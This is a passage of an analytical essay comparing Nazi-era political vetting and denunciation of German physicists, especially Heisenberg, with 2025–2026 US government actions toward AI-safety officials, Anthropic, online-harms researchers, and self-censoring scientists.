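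If the political report was wholly negative, the Notgemeinschaft apparently did not open a funding file, and no scientist assessed the proposal. This makes the bias hard to measure, because the formal test compares verdicts on equally good work by people with different politics, and the archive has no files on applicants who failed at this stage. Among fellowship holders, party members were more likely to get an increase and kept their funding longer. That fits political favouritism, although a proper comparison would also need to account for the quality of the fellows' work.

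By 1937 the checks had become largely unnecessary. The universities had removed most of the people the checks could have caught, and so many academics had joined the party that membership no longer distinguished anyone. The regime was also preparing for war and was short of qualified young researchers, so it had to pay more attention to ability.

Success made the vetting wasteful. Suppose 200 in every 1,000 applicants were people the regime wanted to exclude, and inquiries identified three-quarters of them. A thousand inquiries would lead to 150 rejections. If only ten such people still applied a few years later, the same thousand inquiries would find seven or eight. The regime's opponents would have left or stopped applying, but an observer who counted rejections would think the state had become more tolerant.

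### Staff cuts at NIST in 2025

Unlike the German dismissals, the American cases involved no racial persecution. The people affected lost government jobs, not their citizenship, profession or safety. The comparison covers only how a government decides who may do scientific work for it.

In February 2025 the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Probationary employees are mostly in their first year or two of a federal job and have weaker protection than permanent staff. NIST dismissed around 70 in early March. In June, NIST (2025) listed acting heads for at least six of its offices, including its chief counsel, its chief financial officer and the head of standards coordination. Acting heads are common after a change of administration, so the list is weak evidence of damage.

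Length of service is not a political criterion, and the administration was dismissing probationary employees in many other agencies at the time. But the AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old and had hired most of its people recently, so a larger share of its staff was at risk than in NIST's older laboratories. Article 6 of the German law shows that neutral wording does not prove a neutral purpose. An investigator could test for political targeting by comparing the share of recent hires dismissed in AI safety with the share of equally recent hires dismissed elsewhere in NIST. If the shares were the same, the cuts were probably indiscriminate. A much higher share in AI safety would need explaining, but the reason could still be an ordinary one, such as a decision to spend less on the subject.

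### Collin Burns's four days

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a *Washington Post* report summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The newspaper's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. One added that some senior White House figures had not known about the appointment in advance. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal" and said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

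*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the Commerce Department's account on the day of the removal. The department said Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when it selected Chris Fall. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Both accounts could be true, because the department may have selected Fall after the White House objected to Burns. The department explained what it liked about Fall, but not why it dropped Burns, whom it had already chosen. An objection to Anthropic would explain that and is the likelier reason, but the evidence comes from anonymous sources and no official has confirmed it.

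Fall was a qualified replacement. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* adds that he had just spent nearly four years as a vice-president of MITRE, a research nonprofit. The Munich chair, by contrast, had gone to a mechanical engineer who could not replace the theorist the faculty wanted. The change also did not end CAISI's work with Anthropic. Within two weeks, Axios reported, the department described its testing partnership with the company as continuing under updated terms.

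The government was also entitled to remove the director of CAISI, who serves at its pleasure. Professors in Germany, by contrast, had secure posts until a new law took that security away. If the removal was objectionable, it was because of the reason for it.

### Chris Fall's resignation

Fall himself left three months later. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of CAISI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a department official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. That may be true, but when the department announced Fall as "the next Director" in April, it did not mention a short term. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but Raman was still running both organizations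 in early September (ANSI, *Movers and Shakers*, 2026).

Fall has given no public reason for resigning. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, mentions the resignation alongside the export controls on Anthropic's models, which the department had lifted three weeks before, but does not connect the two. Anthropic had said that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", though the quotation is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. If CAISI had contradicted the officials who imposed the controls, its director might have become unwelcome, but this is a guess. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also reports that one White House AI adviser had left earlier in the year and that another planned to leave by the end of June, so Fall's departure was not isolated.

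MeriTalk counted Fall as the second CAISI director to resign in three months. The first in that count was Burns, but the Commerce Department describes him as a candidate who had not finished joining. By the method Grüttner and Kinas used for German academics, whether a departure is called a resignation matters less than whether the person could have stayed. Burns apparently could not have stayed. Nobody outside the government knows whether Fall could have, so it would be wrong to list him among people removed for political reasons.

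### Conflict of interest or loyalty test

A good argument against appointing someone like Burns is that CAISI tests Anthropic's models and he had come almost directly from the company. Selling his stock removed one financial interest, but he might still have had friends there, shared its views on safety or hoped to return. Federal ethics rules generally bar officials from specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorizes them to take part. A CAISI director who stepped aside from everything involving Anthropic would have missed some of the most important testing of 2026.

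A government could therefore reasonably bar from the post anyone who had recently worked for a major AI developer. The rule would apply equally to people from OpenAI, Google and xAI. It would also have excluded Burns before he moved house, since his career was already known when the department chose him.

The formal test can be adapted to appointments. Let V be the decision to reject a candidate, C the conflict of interest (how recently the person left the company, what stock they hold, what they would supervise), and A the company's standing with the government. A genuine conflict-of-interest rule satisfies

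P(V | C, A) = P(V | C)

Under a neutral rule, a former OpenAI employee and a former Anthropic employee who left equally recently and sold equally valuable holdings should have the same chance of rejection. One case isn't enough to estimate those chances. The reported objection to Burns concerned only Anthropic, although he had also worked at OpenAI. But Anthropic was his more recent employer, so a neutral rule could have led to the same objection. Fall's background outside the AI companies is consistent with either a neutral rule or an objection specific to Anthropic.

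A written rule that predated the appointment would count strongly in the administration's favor, as would records showing that its lawyers had considered whether Burns could step aside from Anthropic's cases and found this unworkable. The questions officials asked would also matter. Dates of employment, shareholdings and past projects are relevant to a conflict of interest, but a candidate's opinion of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is not, and asking about it would bring the process closer to the Staffing Unit's questionnaire.

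The administration's treatment of other people with industry ties is a partial comparison. In 2025 it gave David Sacks, a technology investor who was then its leading AI adviser, ethics waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping some investments. It was evidently willing to manage a conflict of interest when it wanted someone's services. But Sacks advised on policy and did not run a testing laboratory, and an evaluator may need stricter rules than an adviser.

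The public evidence points more to a loyalty test than to a conflict-of-interest rule, mainly because the department accepted Burns's background until the White House noticed it. Some would defend a loyalty test for the director, who helps set priorities and whom an elected government therefore needs to trust, but that defence does not cover the scientists who run the tests. If officials rejected a former Anthropic engineer for a junior post that involved no work on Anthropic's models, but hired engineers from its competitors for the same work, conflict of interest could not explain the difference.

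## Public denunciation of researchers

People who denounce a researcher name the person and the offence in public, so that colleagues, employers and officials hear of it too. The White House, by contrast, never publicly explained its objection to Collin Burns. An accusation counts as a denunciation here if it attacks someone's allegiance instead of a result, threatens state sanction, and cannot be answered by any evidence.

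A physicist who says a rival misread a spectrum is criticizing a result, however rude the wording. A columnist who calls a researcher a traitor is attacking the researcher's loyalty, but the researcher can ignore the accusation if no official is likely to act on it. A prosecutor who charges a researcher with selling secrets also attacks the researcher's loyalty, and threatens prison, but bank records or an alibi could still clear the researcher.

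### The succession to Sommerfeld

Arnold Sommerfeld, who had made Munich a world centre of atomic theory, became an emeritus professor in April 1935. The faculty proposed three of his former students as successors, with Heisenberg as its first choice, followed by Peter Debye and Richard Becker. Supporters of Deutsche Physik and some officials in the Education Ministry had their own candidates. Sommerfeld continued to fill the post for more than four years while the dispute went on.

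Stark already had grievances against Heisenberg. Todorov writes in *Werner Heisenberg* that Heisenberg refused to join a Nazi teachers' rally that Stark organized in Leipzig in November 1933, and that Stark incited students to disrupt Heisenberg's lecture the day after his Nobel Prize was announced. The next year Heisenberg, von Laue, Planck and Walther Nernst all declined to join a declaration of support for Hitler that Stark was promoting.

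Early in 1936 Heisenberg defended relativity and quantum theory in the *Völkischer Beobachter*, the Nazi Party's newspaper. Stark replied in the same issue that this kind of physics should no longer determine who filled teaching posts. The dispute moved to the ministry, where the experimentalists Max Wien and Hans Geiger backed Heisenberg, and for a while he had the advantage.

### "White Jews" in science

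In mid-July 1937 Heisenberg arrived in Munich expecting to take the chair. On 15 July *Das Schwarze Korps* ("The Black Corps"), the weekly newspaper of the SS, published a full-page attack on him titled "'White Jews' in Science". The main article was unsigned, and Stark signed a companion piece endorsing it, though Todorov attributes the main article to him.

The anonymous writer argued that the real threat was the Jewish spirit, and that Germans who carried it should be opposed even more fiercely than Jews, because Jews could not hide where their spirit came from. He claimed that popular slang called such a German a "White Jew". The phrase extended the accusation to people whom the race laws did not reach, such as Heisenberg, who could not refute it by documenting his ancestry.

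The writer then accused Heisenberg of smuggling his defence of relativity into the party newspaper, refusing to join the declaration for Hitler, and dismissing a German assistant in favour of the Jewish physicists Felix Bloch and Guido Beck. A subheading called Heisenberg the "Ossietzky" of physics. The regime had arrested Carl von Ossietzky, a pacifist journalist, in 1933 and sent him to a concentration camp, and he had since won the Nobel Peace Prize. The writer also wrote that representatives of Judaism in German intellectual life "must all be eliminated as the Jews themselves", which was a credible threat because it appeared in the newspaper of the SS.

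Some of the charges were accurate. Heisenberg had published the article and had refused to support the declaration, but neither was a fault in his physics. He could have disputed the story about the assistant, but even disproving it would not have removed the charge about his spirit. He could not point to the success of quantum mechanics either, because his accusers would have seen it as proof of how far the Jewish spirit had spread.

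### Himmler's inquiry

Heisenberg's colleagues defended him, but none of them could protect him from the SS. Sommerfeld wrote a protest, which the rector of Munich University forwarded to the Bavarian culture ministry with a note calling the attack outrageous. Friedrich Hund, Heisenberg's colleague in Leipzig, wrote to the education minister. Within months the Göttingen academy of sciences had elected Heisenberg a corresponding member and the Saxon academy had appointed him to an office.

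Heisenberg therefore wrote to Himmler, asking him either to approve the attack, in which case Heisenberg would resign, or to reject it, restore Heisenberg's honour and protect him from further attacks. Heisenberg's mother passed the letter to Himmler's mother, whom she knew because Heisenberg's grandfather and Himmler's father had belonged to the same hiking club. Prandtl later wrote to Himmler on Heisenberg's behalf.

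The SS investigated Heisenberg for more than eight months and interrogated him in the basement of its Berlin headquarters. Todorov writes that long after the war, Heisenberg still sometimes woke up imagining Gestapo men on the stairs to his bedroom. All three investigators had trained in physics. Heisenberg had helped to examine one of them for his doctorate, and Johannes Juilfs, the most influential, had studied under von Laue. They all came to support Heisenberg against Deutsche Physik.

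Himmler accepted their conclusion for his own reasons. On 21 July 1938 he wrote to Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, that Germany must not lose or silence Heisenberg, who could teach a generation of scientists. Himmler also hoped that Heisenberg might work with SS supporters of the world ice theory, which held that ice was the basic substance of the universe. He wrote to Heisenberg the same day that he disapproved of the attack and had prevented any more. He said he had examined the case with particular care because his family had recommended Heisenberg. He also advised Heisenberg to keep research results separate from the researcher's politics, which meant Heisenberg could no longer credit Einstein without defying the head of the SS.

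Within a year the official verdict on Heisenberg had reversed, although the evidence for his physics had barely changed. Himmler had decided that Heisenberg was not a "White Jew", but he had not told the SS to stop judging physicists in that way. A less famous theorist whose mother did not know the Himmlers could have expected much less help. Heisenberg had also treated the SS as a proper judge of his honour by asking Himmler to rule on it. His main alternative was to emigrate, and in 1938 he turned down offers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago.

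The people who denounced Heisenberg kept him out of Sommerfeld's chair in Munich, even though Himmler had rejected their accusation. The supporters of Deutsche Physik had by then won the backing of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the party. Wilhelm Müller, who had never published in a physics journal and did not belong to the German Physical Society (DPG), succeeded Sommerfeld on 1 December 1939.

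### David Sacks and "regulatory capture"

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the kind of AI system his company was building. David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to get rules written for its own benefit. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

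Sacks had a reasonable case. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. A large developer can afford a department for safety paperwork, while a ten-person start-up may not be able to, so strict rules can protect the large developer from competition. Some customers will also pay more for a model from a company known for caution. Pointing out these interests is ordinary criticism, like that made of drug companies that run trials of their own drugs.

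Evidence can also partly answer the charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California safety law his company had supported exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer about start-ups, though such a law could still burden a competitor as it grows. Even if Anthropic profits from alarm, the alarm may be justified. If Anthropic reports that a model can write a working attack on a browser, its commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, but the result won't depend on Anthropic's motives.

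Sacks came closer to attacking the company's allegiance a few days later, when he wrote that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as a foe of the Trump administration. But he denied that the White House was punishing Anthropic, and pointed out that the White House had approved the sale of Claude, the company's AI model, to every branch of government. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), ruling that officials may criticize opinions they dislike but may not use state power to punish them. Sacks's posts were permissible under that ruling. Four months later the government did begin to punish Anthropic, though nobody has shown that his posts played any part in that.

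### The government's sanctions against Anthropic

The fullest account of that conflict is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which reproduces the main official statements. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. The company's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without human control.

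In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on weapons and surveillance. Amodei defended the weapons restriction on safety grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet do such work reliably and that a mistake could be grave. His argument about surveillance was more political. He said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

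On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the designation implied the company was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied it was essential to it.

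Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and its people "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles", and promised to replace it with "a better and more patriotic service". Neither disputed Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

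Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month transition. Hegseth barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military, and a few days later formally designated it a supply chain risk. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that this label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

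The Pentagon's case against Anthropic began with claims that an engineer could check. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon installs it, and that the Pentagon and outside companies test each new model beforehand. The government did not rebut this evidence, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

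The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No test of Claude could address that concern, and Anthropic could hardly prove its goodwill while disagreeing with the Pentagon in public. Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin found this unconvincing because the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael had also e-mailed Amodei on 4 March, two days after his memorandum, that they were "very close" to a deal.

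On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and that the government had denied the company a fair process. She held that the company was entitled to a permanent injunction, but rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in a parallel case, makes the best argument for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Michael testified that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call it whenever it needed an exception. A commander under attack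 cannot wait for a software company's approval. This is a reason to buy a different model, but it does not justify forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

In the parallel case, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold a second designation of Anthropic, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security work. The majority also found no violation of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

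The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intentions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, explains that the majority considered the company's conduct and not its motives. On that reading, even a loyal company would be a risk if it enforced the same restrictions. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

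Katsas's reading gives the designation a basis independent of Anthropic's politics, but it does not explain the language used on 27 February. Hegseth announced the designation before the Pentagon had produced its risk analysis, in the same post that called for a more patriotic supplier.

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract with its own "safety layer". If that contract ruled out the same two uses, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI, which might suggest a political motive. But Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. If he was right, the two companies had not offered the same terms, and the comparison is weak evidence of political bias.

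Both rulings still stood in late November 2026. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. Lin's ruling covers the other designation, the general ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and the agency orders that carried out Trump's directive. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

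The administration is divided over Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in September that the commerce secretary and the Pentagon disagreed about the company. Lin noted that other agencies had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, which suggests they did not believe its maker was a saboteur. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Mythos and Fable in June were based on a separate security concern.

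Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's loyalty and imposed government sanctions on it. Their statements were largely a denunciation, though less completely so than the attack on Heisenberg, because evidence could answer the technical claims but not the charge of hostility. Their target was a rich company that could sue the government and make it produce its records. Trump also insulted the company's staff, but the sanctions did not stop any of them from working as researchers. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies nevertheless told Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Burns's apparent removal over his work for Anthropic suggests that individuals had some reason to worry.

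### Visa bans on people who work on online harms

On 23 December 2025, two months before the conflict with Anthropic became public policy, the State Department barred five named Europeans from the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "radical activists" and accused them of "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" into suppressing American opinions.

Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, championed the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies harmful content and campaigns against it. Clare Melford heads the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon lead HateAid, a German organization that helps victims of online abuse.

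Ahmed's centre also tests AI models. In 2025 its researchers posed as 13-year-olds, asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged about half of its 1,200 answers harmful. OpenAI or anyone else could dispute that figure by repeating the questions or arguing about what counts as harmful.

A government may decide which foreigners to admit, and some of the five had done more than publish research. In August 2024, Breton wrote to Elon Musk, the owner of X, reminding him of his duties under European law just before Musk interviewed Trump on the platform. Even the European Commission distanced itself from the letter. An organization that persuades advertisers to leave a newspaper is also using economic pressure, and people who care about free speech can reasonably object to it.

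The sanction affected all five, but it affected Ahmed most, a British citizen living in the United States as a permanent resident with his American wife and child. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him.

Rubio accused the five of hostility to American speech, the nearest equivalent to disloyalty for foreigners, who owe the United States no allegiance. Evidence could in principle answer part of this accusation, for example by showing that an organization had published its findings and never asked a platform to remove anything. But the law he relied on lets the secretary of state exclude people whose presence he believes could seriously harm American foreign policy, and proof that every figure in a report was correct might not change that belief.

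A less public measure may affect many more researchers. Reuters reported that a State Department cable of 2 December 2025 told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers, had worked in areas such as fact-checking, content moderation and online safety. Officers were to refuse applicants who had taken part in censoring protected speech in the United States. Nobody accuses the applicants in public, so this is vetting rather than denunciation. But an engineer who once tested a chatbot for harmful answers might have to persuade a consular officer that this was not censorship, without the lawyers and public support that Anthropic had.

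## How researchers adapt their judgement without being ordered to

A foreign engineer who hears about the visa checks may stop testing chatbots for harmful answers before any consular officer asks about it. This is accommodation, a change in what researchers study, say or conclude that they make without an order, to avoid political trouble. It leaves fewer traces than other ways of influencing science, such as bans and dismissals, which create records. The engineer need not tell anyone about the change of plan and may later remember it as a loss of interest.

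Researchers accommodate political pressure in several ways, some more harmful than others. A researcher who only changes words, writing "extreme weather" instead of "climate change", still reports the same data, and a careful reader can find the result. Changing topics leaves a question unanswered. Staying silent hides an existing finding or leaves a colleague without support. Changing a conclusion does the most harm, because readers then believe something the data do not support.

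An AI evaluator could easily change a conclusion. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 200 malicious requests. The model clearly refuses 150, clearly helps with 20, and declines the other 30 but still gives a useful hint. If the evaluator counts those 30 responses as help, the model complied with 25 per cent of the requests, compared with 10 per cent if they count as refusals. Both rules are defensible, so nobody could tell from the report if the evaluator picked the second because the developer has friends in the government.

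### Accommodation by German physicists and their main funder

The DFG describes some of its own conduct under National Socialism as "pre-emptive obedience". The clearest example is from spring 1933, when the DFG, then called the Notgemeinschaft, stopped giving fellowships to "non-Aryans" months before the interior ministry ruled on the matter. This complete ban went further than the law the Notgemeinschaft cited by analogy, which only set a quota for "non-Aryan" students.

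Historians know about this decision because the vice-president described it in a letter to the ministry. Other evidence has disappeared. The historian Lothar Mertens, whose work the German Research Foundation summarizes, looked for the files of researchers funded up to 1933 and found that more than a hundred were missing, all on people of Jewish descent. Someone had apparently thrown them away in the mid-1930s because those people could no longer apply.

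The Notgemeinschaft's president, Friedrich Schmidt-Ott, also offered to change its research topics. In November 1933 he wrote to the heads of its member universities, naming research on race, national values and the health of the German people as future priorities.

Max Planck's reply to Otto Hahn, that 150 people would want the posts of 30 protesting professors, explains why individuals who disliked the dismissals still kept quiet. If a replacement is always available, a professor who protests loses his career without changing anything. Walker largely confirms this for individual protests in *The German Physical Society under National Socialism in Context*. Some physicists left quietly and James Franck resigned in public, but neither response had any effect because competent colleagues were ready to take over. The ministry moved Richard Becker to Göttingen against his will, and he still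 taught there. Nobody tried the joint protest that Hahn had proposed, so Planck's prediction about it remains untested.

Planck and Heisenberg then looked for good physicists who were "Aryan" enough for the regime to accept. Their aim of rebuilding their subject was reasonable, but Walker points out that by limiting their search in this way they appeared to accept the policy of dismissing Jews and hiring only "Aryans".

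The German Physical Society (DPG) faced a similar choice over the Planck Medal, its highest honour. It made no award from 1934 to 1936 because the earlier winners were the kind of theorists Deutsche Physik attacked. When it resumed in 1937, the favourites were Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger. Born was a Jewish émigré, so the society ruled him out. Schrödinger was not Jewish, but he had voluntarily resigned his post in Berlin, which the government might take as criticism.

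Planck suggested discreetly asking the education ministry whether it objected to Schrödinger receiving the medal. In a letter quoted by Hoffmann and Walker, Clemens Schäfer wrote that he could vote yes only if the ministry "explicitly agreed". The ministry gave its assurances and Schrödinger got the medal. He was an excellent choice scientifically, but the DPG had invited the ministry to veto him. The DPG kept consulting the ministry about later candidates. The ministry was willing to accept Louis de Broglie but rejected Enrico Fermi because Fermi's wife was Jewish.

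Heisenberg sent in his own nominations in January 1938, while the SS was still investigating him. He put Pascual Jordan first and Fermi second, and advised against giving the next medal to a foreigner. He wrote that Jordan had contributed as much as Born to the discovery of quantum mechanics, and that it was "not possible" at the moment to honour Born. He did not mention that Jordan was an enthusiastic National Socialist. His high opinion of Jordan's physics was probably sincere and is easy to defend. But he had already applied a political criterion by accepting that Born could not be a candidate, and an honest comparison of the remaining names could not correct that.

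Ludwig Prandtl's letter to Himmler in Heisenberg's defence shows how far a scientist could adapt his language without changing his conclusion. Prandtl wrote that some "non-Aryan" researchers had peddled inferior work "with the peculiar industry of their race". He then cited Heinrich Hertz as a first-rate Jewish researcher, and argued that science has to accept a physical law whoever discovered it, because later discoveries rest on it. The argument was sound, and a plainer letter might have failed. But Prandtl defended the theory by endorsing contempt for many of the people its opponents were persecuting. The letter alone is not enough to tell whether this was accommodation or prejudice he actually held.

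German physicists accommodated the regime much more in their speeches, appointments and prizes than in their published results. Karl Mey, the DPG's president, filled his conference speeches with praise for Hitler, but Walker finds that most physics journals stayed remarkably free of open political influence. Physicists went on publishing about relativity and citing Einstein. When supporters of Deutsche Physik wrote for the professional journals, they had to stick to old-fashioned physics and leave out the politics.

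### Self-censorship in surveys and published papers

The closest modern study of accommodation concerns American health researchers. In July 2003 a Republican congressman, Patrick Toomey, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research. Four of the grants were for studies of sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That autumn a congressional staff member accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 other grants. A conservative lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended all of them and withdrew no money.

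For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers about what they did next, then surveyed all 162 scientists who led the grants. Of the 82 who replied, 51 per cent had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from later applications. One researcher explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".

About a quarter of the researchers had changed more than their wording. Seventeen per cent had dropped a study or decided not to renew one, and 7 per cent had reframed their work, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. One researcher had included abstinence in a study despite believing that research had already shown it did not work. Four people had changed jobs, and one of them had left academic research. About 10 per cent said the attack had strengthened their commitment,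 but they censored themselves too.

Most researchers who changed their wording considered the change cosmetic, and NIH staff often recommended it. But some said the staff's suggestions occasionally amounted to "doing a different project", so rewording could also change the topic. Only a third of the researchers thought the controversy had reduced their own chances of NIH funding, apparently because they trusted the new wording to disguise their work.

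Kempner acknowledges that the study cannot prove the controversy caused these changes. The researchers were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and those who replied may have been unusual. Three people declined to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic. The true share would be about 26 per cent if none of the 80 who did not reply had changed their wording, and about 75 per cent if all of them had. Even 26 per cent is high, given that nobody lost a grant in the controversy.

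Federal agencies cancelled grants in 2025, and several groups have since surveyed American researchers about how they responded. SciOPS, a survey panel at Arizona State University, asked scientists in several fields what they had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers. Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield (2026) asked about state laws that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender in *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*. Times Higher Education reports on a survey of political scientists by the research group Bright Line Watch.

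| Survey | Respondents | Changed wording | Avoided or dropped topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner | 82 | 51% | 17% |
| SciOPS | 280 | 55% | Over a third |
| Ruediger and colleagues | 4,003 | No figure | 20% |
| Bright Line Watch | 760 | No figure | About 20% |

These figures measure different things. The SciOPS figure for wording includes people who "reviewed or adjusted" the key words in their proposals, according to *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, a Techdirt article by two of the survey's researchers. It may therefore count scientists who reviewed a word and kept it. The article also reports that 43 per cent had warned students or collaborators to be careful in public.

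Ruediger and colleagues found that 29 per cent of the researchers they surveyed in the 21 states with laws on teaching had avoided a research topic because of state law or policy. These laws mainly govern what professors may teach, so many of those researchers probably gave up more than the law required. Researchers in education and nursing were more likely than others to have changed their plans, and mathematicians were less likely.

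Researchers sometimes go further than an order requires. In March 2025 managers at the Agriculture Department's research service sent staff a memo telling them to avoid more than a hundred words and phrases in agreements and contracts, about a third of them related to climate change. Government Executive (2026) reports that one scientist and his union decided to avoid the terms in research papers as well, which the memo, as described, did not cover.

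### What self-report can and cannot show

Surveys can show why researchers think they acted, which a list of publications can't, but they are less reliable on what would have happened otherwise. A researcher may blame politics for dropping a project that was failing anyway, or may have changed course without noticing. Respondents could also overstate the effect of politics out of resentment, since 85 per cent of those in the SciOPS survey rated the changes in science policy "very negative", or understate it out of fear.

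Researchers also face pressure from colleagues, not only from governments. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark et al., 2023) cites surveys in which between 9 and 25 per cent of academics, and 43 per cent of doctoral students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. Right-leaning academics censored themselves more than left-leaning ones. A professor who avoids a topic may therefore fear colleagues more than the White House, and some of this self-censorship predates the present administration.

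Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, avoided the problem of self-report by counting words in papers. In February 2025 the American press published a list of words that federal agencies were using to screen grants and documents. Rohner and colleagues collected about 28,000 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists usually release such papers before journal review, so the wording reflects their choices at about the time of writing. The researchers used a language model to check whether each listed word in a paper's summary referred to gender, race or the environment, because "equity" in economics often means shares in a company.

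The study compared American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those that depend on it less. After the list appeared, the share of papers using a listed word in one of the three senses fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. That is a substantial fall, since only about 11 per cent of papers in the sample used a listed word in this way. Few economists rely on federal grants, and the fall also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which suggests that authors were being cautious and had not simply lost the money for a project.

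About half of the fall came from papers mainly about gender, race or the environment, so some economists may have changed their topics as well as their words. But the evidence is not strong. So large a difference would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time, and the fall was smaller and not statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university instead of by the whole team. In February 2026, using fewer papers and a different measure of dependence on federal money, they had estimated a fall of 7.5 points, three times the later figure.

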